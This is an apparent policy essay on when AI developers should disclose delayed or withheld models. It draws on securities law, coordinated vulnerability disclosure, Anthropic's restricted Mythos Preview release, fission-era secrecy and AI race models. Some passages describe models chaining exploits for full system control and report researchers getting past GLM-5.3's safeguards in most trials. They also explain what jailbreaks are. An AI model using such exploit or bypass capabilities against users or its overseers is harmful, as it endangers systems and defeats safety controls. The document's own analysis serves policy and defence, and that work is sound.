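American securities law also has no general rule requiring companies to disclose everything material as soon as it happens. The Supreme Court wrote in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), it held that investors cannot use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over silence alone. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Stock exchanges ask listed companies to release important news promptly, but they generally allow them to keep some matters confidential,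 and investors usually cannot enforce those rules in court.

A listed developer might finish a model in January, expect to release it in March, and shelve it in February after a failed biological test. If the company has never mentioned a release date, it can probably stay silent for several weeks. If its chief executive tells analysts in late February that the launch is on schedule, investors can sue. In its next financial report, the company must discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its revenue. A long delay to its main product would probably qualify, but a six-week delay might begin and end between two reports.

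While the company kept the delay secret, executives who knew about it could not legally trade on it. The company could not tell a favoured shareholder without telling everyone, although it could tell evaluators who had agreed to keep it confidential. If the news leaked, the company might have to comment, and anything it said would have to be accurate.

A coordinated delay would be harder to hide because listed companies must report a material agreement outside their ordinary business within four business days of signing it. A contract between two developers to hold back their best models might well count. If so, investors would learn of the pause within days, as would any lawyer considering another antitrust suit like Buist v. Anthropic.

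Whether a delay is material also depends on the size of the company. Anthropic sells little besides its models, and the jump in its share price after the November announcement suggests that investors thought the news mattered. The same delay at Google might not be material to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. A developer with no publicly traded securities would not have to file these reports. The public would therefore learn about a dangerous model from one company and not from another, for reasons unrelated to the danger.

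Even when investor law requires disclosure, the company has to explain the effect on its business. A developer could write that "additional testing" had delayed a product and would reduce revenue by a certain amount, without mentioning pathogens, as long as the omission did not make the statement misleading. The public would learn that the product was being held back and perhaps for how long, but very little about why.

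### When the Attorney General can postpone disclosure

The SEC's 2023 rules on cyberattacks offer a model for keeping material news secret for a limited time. A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details if disclosing them would interfere with its response.

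The company can wait longer only if the US Attorney General decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing. The first postponement can last up to 30 days and the second up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 days, but only for national security. After those 120 days, the company would need an exemption from the SEC.

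AT&T used the rule in 2024, after hackers copied records of calls and texts involving nearly all of its mobile customers. The company learned of the hackers' claim on April 19. The Justice Department approved postponements on May 9 and June 5, and AT&T announced the theft on July 12, so customers went almost three months without knowing that criminals had their records. The company disclosed both approval dates in its filing, which let the public see afterwards how long the government had delayed the news.

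Anthropic itself decided what to redact from METR's assessment, and there is no fixed date for publishing the missing evidence. Under the cyber rule, the company has to persuade an official that publication would be dangerous, and the secrecy ends on a set date unless the official renews it. But the official may have other motives, since a government that wanted to use a newly discovered hacking technique could find reasons to keep it secret.

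The rule would probably require a listed AI developer to report a material theft of its model weights. It would not require the developer to report a model it shelved after a failed safety test, because nobody had broken into its systems, so the developer would not need the Attorney General's permission to stay silent.

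## Claude Mythos Preview and the practice of delaying news of software flaws

Security researchers who find a dangerous flaw in software such as a web browser usually tell its maker first and everyone else weeks or months later. In April 2026 Anthropic drew on this practice when it held back a whole model. It offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it for defence, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Researchers usually set a date when the secrecy ends, as the SEC's rule on cyberattacks does, and they have done so for long enough to learn what such dates achieve.

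### How coordinated disclosure works

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure normally has four steps:

1. The finder describes the flaw privately to the software's maker.
2. A deadline starts to run.
3. The maker writes a repair, called a patch, and users install it.
4. The finder publishes the technical details, which help other people check the patch and protect their own systems.

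In an older version of the practice, the software's maker chose when a flaw would be made public. Researchers who later joined Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had worked that way for more than a decade before the team existed. Many patches took over six months, according to Project Zero (2019), and some makers never produced one. The team therefore began setting the date itself and publishing whether or not a patch was ready.

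From 2021, Project Zero gave makers 90 days to release a patch, and gave users another 30 days to install it if the maker met the deadline. On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule in *Policy and Disclosure*. Project Zero now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it. The period will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. Flaws that attackers are already using still fall under a separate Google policy with a seven-day deadline. The team may publish early if the details are already public or the maker asks, and it occasionally allows more time for hardware flaws.

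AI is the reason for the change. Attackers with language models find flaws faster, so they are more likely to have also found a flaw that is being kept secret. They can also work out almost immediately what a patch repairs, which makes the extra 30 days nearly useless. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

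The same developments also make publication more dangerous. Project Zero used to argue that publishing an unrepaired flaw barely helped attackers, because turning it into a reliable attack took a lot of skilled work. That argument is weaker when a model can do the work. Silvanovich accepts that cutting the deadline to 30 days immediately could have harmed users, and says the team is therefore shortening it in stages. Makers had also warned that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible.

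In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of telling the public much sooner that a flaw exists, about a week after reporting it (Willis, 2025). The notice names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but it leaves out anything that would help someone find the flaw. Willis wanted to help companies that build on other companies' products. A phone manufacturer, for example, may not know that its chip supplier has a flaw to repair.

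The team lists these notices in a public table, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025). On November 3, 2026, the table included six flaws that makers had not fixed by the deadline. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and Google had known about three of them since March. The table showed the public that Google was late without explaining how to attack a phone.

### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

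By July 2025, software makers had met the final deadline for fixing 95.5% of the flaws that Project Zero reported under its 90-day policy. Project Zero also found that one maker's responses to reports about the same product became 40% faster over seven years, and that another maker doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero produced these figures about its own policy and chose the two examples, and makers may have had other reasons to get faster.

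Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang did a more careful test in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that normally published flaws 45 days after telling the software's maker. They compared how likely makers were to release a patch at any given moment when a flaw was already public and when it was still secret, allowing for differences such as the flaw's severity.

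Disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely. For example, if a maker has a 1% chance of finishing a patch on any given day while the flaw is secret, the patch would typically take about ten weeks. If disclosure raises that chance to 2.4%, the typical wait falls to about four weeks.

The researchers did not assign flaws to the two groups at random, so something they could not measure may explain part of the difference. Their data are from the early 2000s, and they measured the effect of publishing a flaw, not of threatening to publish it later. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that companies act faster when outsiders know about a problem. It doesn't show that users were safer overall, because attackers learned about the published flaws too.

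### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

An embargo becomes harder to manage when many companies must repair the same flaw. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in how processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next. A malicious program could use traces of this guesswork to read other programs' data, such as passwords. Spectre affected nearly every modern computer and phone.

Jann Horn of Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and ARM about the flaws on June 1, 2017. Other researchers independently found the flaws over the following months. The chip makers brought in large companies that could help fix them, including Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, and the group agreed to publish on January 9, 2018. Project Zero normally allowed 90 days before disclosure, but it kept these flaws secret for 216.

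The repairs revealed the secret. In late 2017, the developers of Linux, an operating system built in public, rushed through a major change to its memory protection with little explanation, and outsiders began guessing at the cause. On December 26 an AMD engineer posted a message explaining why AMD's chips did not need the change, which strongly hinted at the flaw. The technology site The Register published a story on January 2, and the companies released the details the next day, six days earlier than planned. Smaller cloud providers outside the group had to start protecting their customers after the news was public.

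The US government was not in the group either. Intel told Congress that it had not informed officials before publication because it had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said it had left the decision about informing the government to the chip makers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers in advance, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba.

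Members of Congress objected to the delay and the choice of who was told. A House committee wrote to seven companies in January 2018, asking how they had set up the embargo and whether they had considered its effect on businesses outside it. At a Senate hearing in July, Senator Maggie Hassan complained that the companies had known of the flaws for six months before telling the Department of Homeland Security. Other senators worried that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws through Chinese companies and used them against American computers.

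The companies had a sensible reason to keep the group small, and even then, the early leak shows how difficult secrecy was. But they chose members for their ability to help with repairs, and nobody was responsible for telling the people who defend government systems. Project Zero now generally refuses to share its reports with third parties. It says embargo groups increase the risk of leaks, slow patches and choose their members inconsistently.

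### What Anthropic found and who got access

The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview through a leak from Anthropic's content management system, according to Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that over a few weeks the model found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

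Anthropic was concerned about the model's ability to find flaws, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about its ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into a complete attack. In the Linux kernel, for example, the model linked several flaws so that an ordinary user could take full control of a machine.

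The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly. This supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but does not settle whether it was too dangerous to release.

Anthropic gave eleven named partners access to the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but the announcement did not name them. Participants could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they gave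 the model and $125 for every million it produced.

The company said it was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, so the government did not learn about the model from the press, as it had about Meltdown. Partners were to share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able". They first worked under confidentiality agreements, which an Anthropic spokeswoman quoted by Tech Brew said the partners had requested. In May the company relaxed the agreements so that important findings could spread more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for such a change because the programme excluded most of them.

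### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Anthropic released far more information about Claude Mythos Preview than developers usually provide about a model they are holding back. Its model card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, was 244 pages long. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the company's first model card for a model it was not selling commercially. Anthropic also published technical details of some flaws that software makers had already patched.

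Anthropic kept the other flaws secret but published a hash of its description of each one. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a text, and nobody can work backwards from it to the text. When Anthropic later publishes a description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had already written that exact description when it published the hash. This prevents a company from inventing a discovery afterwards, but it cannot show that the description was accurate.

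Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of these hashes. Until the company reports a flaw to the software's maker, the entry shows only the hash and a date. After the report, the entry also shows how serious the flaw is. The name of the software and the type of flaw are added when the disclosure period ends.

As of November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and to its knowledge the maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12%. These figures include flaws found by other Claude models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94% as real. There were too few people, many of them volunteers, to check the reports and write patches.

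Anthropic also missed its own deadlines. Its policy was to publish flaws after 90 days, or earlier if a patch came out. In June the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten findings had passed the deadline unpublished and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some serious flaws were still overdue, without giving a number. The company was allowing the software's maintainers another 30 days and would start publishing those reports on January 1, 2027.

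Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws it reports from that date and 45 days for less serious ones. But its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets it grant a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress, and adjust any deadline in "extenuating circumstances". Waiting may have been kinder to volunteers with hundreds of reports to read, but it also meant that outsiders could not tell from a published deadline when they would get the information. Project Zero is moving the other way, toward deadlines that run automatically.

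### How Anthropic eased the restrictions

Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It widened access in stages, first to Mythos Preview and then to its successors.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations |
| June 2 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
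| June 9 | A small group for Mythos 5; the public for Fable 5, the same model with safeguards |
| October 6 | Security teams that qualified for one of three levels of access |
| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists for Mythos 5.2; the public for Fable 5.2 |

The government's June order interrupted this sequence for about three weeks. By November the price had also fallen, to about a third of Mythos Preview's. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists starting prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens.

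An outsider could not have predicted these dates. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, said that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that the company had yet to develop. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later. The release was consistent with that statement, because Fable 5 did not give the public the full cyber abilities. But Anthropic had never said what test the safeguards would have to pass, so readers could see that the restriction had eased but could not tell whether the company had met the standard it had in mind in April.

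### The antitrust concern about the partners

Singh warned that Project Glasswing could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. More than 40 powerful companies were exchanging technical information in private, and American officials have said that exchanging information can be illegal even if the companies don't fix prices. Singh also thought a court might see the programme as a group boycott, in which companies agree to shut out their competitors.

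Restricting the model to partners could harm their competitors. Google, for example, could repair its browser with a model that a smaller browser company could not use. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, was a partner, but most of its smaller rivals were not. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not on the list of partners, and Singh could not find out how Anthropic had set its criteria.

It is much less clear whether this amounts to an illegal agreement. A company may generally choose its own customers, and Anthropic appears to have chosen these. To prove a boycott, a plaintiff would need evidence that the partners had agreed with one another, or with Anthropic, to keep others out. The programme also grew fourfold within two months, which is evidence against a boycott. The information exchange is the more serious risk, because companies that meet to discuss flaws could easily start discussing products.

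Singh proposed that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which the department would publish. The department could have limited what partners exchanged and how long their exclusive access lasted. It issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the pandemic. The request would also have forced Anthropic to explain its criteria in public, which would have been useful even if the programme was legal.

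### When rivals showed comparable models

OpenAI was the first rival to show similar results. The Decoder reports that AISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same tests and found it about as capable as Mythos Preview. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. In two of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which only Mythos Preview had done before. The simulated network had no active defences, so a real one would have been harder to break into.

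AISI compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 rather than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was selling by June 2, so the tests probably took place within eight weeks of the Mythos announcement. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview was ahead again, completing the company break-in in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. The newer version also solved a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had solved before.

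A model with strong cyber capabilities that anyone could download followed about five months after Claude Mythos Preview. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 but initially held back its weights for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for withholding weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu had released the weights by early September. On September 17 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

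Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers, who work at Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the method. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the Chinese model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Blanco also cites the AI writer Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. The lack of attributed attacks is mildly reassuring, but attackers rarely say which model they used.

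None of this shows that Anthropic's announcement sped up its rivals. OpenAI had started a programme of vetted access for security work in February, two months before the announcement, according to Willison (2026). On April 14 it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI described the release as preparation for more capable models due within months, though the timing looks like a response to Anthropic. OpenAI had probably also done much of the work on GPT-5.5 by April 14, since developers take months to train and test such a model.

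AISI's explanation also makes the announcement a less likely cause. AISI thinks cyber skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of models getting better at programming and working independently, so a developer can develop them without trying to. Testing whether the announcement had an effect would require evidence from inside the companies, such as a decision to move staff or computing power to cyber work after April 7. Such an effect is at least possible for Zhipu, which had four months to react, but nobody has published evidence of one.

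Defenders had a short head start of roughly five months before anyone could download a comparable model. Two months after that, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That figure excludes the partners' repairs to their own software.

### GPT-2 and the charge of marketing

Critics accused AI developers of exaggerating danger for publicity long before Mythos Preview. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already published their own copy in August.

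Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of seeking attention and complained that they could not check its claims about a model they could not use. Singh describes GPT-2 as an example of AI companies "crying wolf", since the large-scale harm that OpenAI warned about did not follow. This outcome made later warnings easier to dismiss, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's decision was wrong, because a precaution against an uncertain danger can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small.

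Singh reports that critics made the same charge about Mythos Preview, calling the restrictions a marketing gimmick that gave Anthropic an excuse not to share its model widely. Anthropic did benefit, since the announcement presented its product as the most powerful of its kind and famous companies became customers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei used the model as his leading example when arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous releases.

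Outsiders had much better evidence in 2026 than in 2019. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a prediction of how people might behave, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws in other organisations' software. The patches those organisations wrote were evidence that the flaws were real. AISI confirmed the jump in ability, and the independent developer Simon Willison also thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

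A restriction can be both good marketing and good policy, so evidence that a company gained from it says very little about whether it was justified. Outsiders can judge the danger if they have independently checked evidence. They still have to ask whether the company chose the least restrictive response. Anthropic's case is less complete on this point because it published neither its criteria for partners nor its test for a wider release.

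### What fixed deadlines could do for delay notices

A delay notice could work like one of Project Zero's reports. The developer would send the full notice to a regulator in confidence. About a week later, the public would learn that the developer was holding back a model and when the rest of the notice would come out. The regulator would publish it on that date, say 90 days after receiving it, unless an official renewed the secrecy and gave a reason. The deadline would apply only to the secrecy, so it would never force the developer to release a dangerous model.

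The main advantage of a public deadline is that nobody would have to decide to publish. A developer that controls the timing can always find a reason to wait another month, and Anthropic's overdue disclosures of flaws suggest that even a company that has promised to be open does this. If the public knows the date, everyone can see when a deadline is missed, as they could with Google's missed deadlines in Project Zero's table.

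Project Zero gives serious flaws no extra time because, as Silvanovich argues, the severity of a flaw does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. By the same reasoning, a regulator should not keep a notice secret for a year merely because the capability is alarming. It should also ask how soon other developers will have the same capability. For Mythos Preview, this took a few months, after which keeping its general abilities secret would have protected very little.

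The comparison has a serious weakness, because a dangerous capability may have no equivalent of a software patch. Publishing the details of a patched flaw is fairly safe, at least for people who have installed the patch. If Northgate, the invented developer whose model helped beginners plan the production of a pathogen, filed its notice on March 3, a 90-day deadline would expire on June 1. Northgate might have added good safeguards to its own model by then, but people would be just as vulnerable to the pathogen, and a detailed account of the test could still be just as useful to a terrorist.

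Mythos Preview was an easier case because the danger came from flaws that defenders could fix one at a time. Each patch made the model and its later imitators slightly less dangerous. In biology, the nearest equivalents, such as better screening of DNA orders and stocks of vaccines, take years. If a developer delayed a model because of biological risks, a fixed deadline would suit disclosure of the delay, its dates and the general type of danger. The technical evidence would instead need review at fixed intervals and might never become public.

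Another difference is who sets the deadline for disclosure. Project Zero can put pressure on Apple or Samsung because it knows about the flaw and does not need their permission to publish. When an AI developer discovers a danger in its own model, there is no outsider to hold it to a deadline. An evaluator could do so only if its contract let it publish without the developer's consent. Otherwise, a law would have to require the developer to notify the regulator and start the countdown to disclosure.

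Some AI problems do closely resemble software flaws. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards, and the same wording may work on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an earlier proposal based on software disclosure, suggested that developers tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can train its model to refuse the request or add a filter, often within days, and publishing the details afterwards would do little harm. If a jailbreak was the only reason for holding back a model, the developer could reasonably face the same 30-day deadline that Project Zero will soon set for everyone else.

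## What rivals and foreign states infer from notices and from silence

Rival developers and foreign governments would also read a public delay notice, and they might notice if an expected announcement never came. In a well-documented case from 1939 and 1940, physicists in the United States gradually stopped publishing research that could lead to an atomic bomb. Their silence kept a valuable measurement from Germany, but it also helped a Soviet physicist guess what they were doing.

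### The campaign to withhold fission papers

In December 1938, scientists in Europe discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power an electricity plant or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed Szilard's campaign for secrecy from the physicists' papers and interviews.

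On February 2, 1939, Szilard sent a letter, now in the UC San Diego Library, to Frédéric Joliot, who led a research group in Paris. He warned about bombs and promised to cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told Joliot about his fission experiments but did not mention secrecy. The French therefore had good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited. In March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

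Szilard and Fermi had independently found the same thing. After German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on March 15, Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. At the end of the month, a friend of Szilard's cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals to record who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until publication seemed safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists backed the plan, and a group in Washington promised to withhold future papers.

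Joliot's group replied that the plan was "very reasonable" but too late, because a news service had already reported the Washington group's work. That work concerned a harmless side effect of fission, but the news service had wrongly described the French discovery as confirming it. The US government's official history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, instead gives a letter in the *Physical Review* as the reason. The French cable, which Weart prints, is better evidence.

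The French had other reasons to refuse. They thought a bomb was many years away, disliked secrecy on principle, and might have struggled to fund their research on nuclear power if others published first. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed by two refugees, and they expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. A developer that didn't want to join a coordinated delay could give most of the same reasons today.

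On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, though the true figure is about 2.5. Physicists in Germany promptly wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and a British physicist warned his government. Weart concludes that the paper prompted official research programmes in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

### Censorship by the physicists themselves

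In February 1940 Szilard, still pressing for secrecy, asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually persuaded him to keep it secret.

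German physicists later measured carbon for themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American result "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. His caution is sensible, because even a working reactor would have left the Germans far from a bomb.

Secrecy misled friendly scientists too. The British followed French refugees in thinking carbon an unlikely choice, and Soviet scientists did not seriously consider it at first. An AI developer that hides a safety finding from its enemies may also hide it from other developers that need it.

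In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley on a step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. It let harmless papers through and withheld the rest, which Breit expected to publish eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

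Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because German troops were overrunning France. His method was also better, because it needed only a few editors to cooperate and didn't depend on every laboratory trusting every other one, as Szilard's had.

### What the missing papers gave away

In 1940, Georgy Flerov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Two years later, while serving in the Red Army, he came across some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's short profile, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one.

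Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet programme, gave a similar account to the American weapons scientist Herbert York. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, quotes him as saying that the lack of American response to Flerov's discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing the bomb.

The missing papers were one clue among several, because Soviet leaders also had spies. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit secret reports about British and American work with drawing the Kremlin's attention to nuclear physics. According to the Wilson Center's introduction to a 1944 letter from Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet project, Stalin's scientists and the intelligence reports both prompted him to begin a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

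The journals were a good clue because their silence was selective. American physicists had been publishing freely on fission, then stopped while their country was still neutral and other physics papers kept appearing. Only an expert was likely to notice the gap. Even then, Flerov could infer only that a project probably existed, not that graphite worked as a moderator.

### The inference in numbers

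Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has a dangerous new capability. A laboratory that has one files a public notice 70% of the time. Any other laboratory files one 5% of the time, perhaps because it is overcautious or wants attention. Out of 100 such laboratories, the numbers would be:

| | Files a notice | Stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 14 | 6 | 20 |
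| Does not have it | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Suppose 20 of 100 laboratories have the capability, and 14 of those 20 file a notice, as do four of the other 80. A rival that knows only these figures would start with a 20% estimate that a given laboratory has the capability. If the laboratory files a notice, the estimate rises to about 78%, because 14 of the 18 laboratories that file have the capability. If it stays silent, the estimate falls to about 7%, because six of the 82 silent laboratories have it.

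A stricter filing rule makes silence more informative. If a law raised the filing rate among laboratories with the capability from 70% to 98%, a rival's estimate of the chance that a silent laboratory has the capability would fall to about 0.5%. This would make honest laboratories with nothing to report look safer, along with any laboratory that broke the law by not filing.

Rivals learn much less from silence if they don't know when to expect a notice. No law now appears to require delay notices, so a quiet developer may have a dangerous model, a delayed product or nothing new. Rivals can still look for gaps in a pattern, as Flerov did. If a developer that has released a model every two months misses a date, or leaves its usual biological tests out of a safety report, competitors will wonder why.

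### Sealed and aggregate filings

If a regulator keeps every notice secret, the rival's estimate stays at 20% whether or not the laboratory files. If one sealed notice in ten leaked, a rival that learned of a notice would raise its estimate to 78%, while one that heard nothing would lower it only to about 19%. Sealing the notices therefore makes silence nearly uninformative, but does not protect a laboratory whose notice leaks.

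An aggregate report, which combines several companies' filings without naming them, is more useful because other developers learn that they should probably test their own models, while a thief learns almost nothing about whose weights to steal. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of having the capability, the chance that at least one has it is 67% before the report. That rises to 84% if the regulator reports that exactly one company filed a notice, but the estimate for any particular developer barely moves, from 20% to 21%.

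The protection depends on the number of companies. With only two developers, a report of one notice would raise the estimate for each to about 43%. If one of the five developers did not file, it can exclude itself, which raises its estimate for each of the other four to 25%.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No*, suggest a different way to inform the public without disclosing capabilities. Developers would keep a record of every consequential decision. A supervisor would read the evidence, and the public would get a summary showing that the record existed, who made the decision and whether anyone had challenged it. If developers kept such records for ordinary releases as well as delays, a record's existence would not reveal a dangerous model. But the summary would also include what happened after the decision, so it could still disclose a delay unless the supervisor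 let the developer withhold that part temporarily.

### A race between AI developers

These calculations show only what a rival would believe. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what rivals would do, using a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

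A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They did this under three conditions, where n is the number of teams and safety can never exceed 1:

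- No team knows any capability, even its own. Every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en).
- Each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks.
- Every team knows every capability. The leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes big risks when the race is close.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

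| Race | Nobody knows | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, with skill more important (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Milder rivals, with risk-taking more important (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Both races are safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that does not know whether it is ahead gains little from cutting corners. However, real developers know a good deal about their own models, so public notices mostly affect what they know about one another's. In the table, sharing that knowledge makes the race between bitter rivals more dangerous and the race between milder rivals safer.

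In the model, only weak teams take large risks when capabilities are private, and a weak team can win only if the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes large risks if another team is close behind. The model is therefore not a general argument for secrecy, although the paper summarises its result as information increasing the danger. The paper also acknowledges that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

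### When revealing capabilities lowers the risk

In this model the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a race between two states to build a dangerous military technology in which luck also affects who wins, and a parameter sets how decisive a lead is.

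Suppose one state's score is 0.2 higher than the other's. The higher-scoring state has a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 77% if it is 6, and 98% if it is 20. States have more reason to give up safety for speed when a small lead is likely to win the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information unless the race was highly decisive. In one simulation of bitter rivals, public information stopped being safer at a decisiveness of about 6. With public information, a state can see that it is too far behind to win by cutting corners, but two states can also see that they are nearly level, which encourages both to take risks.

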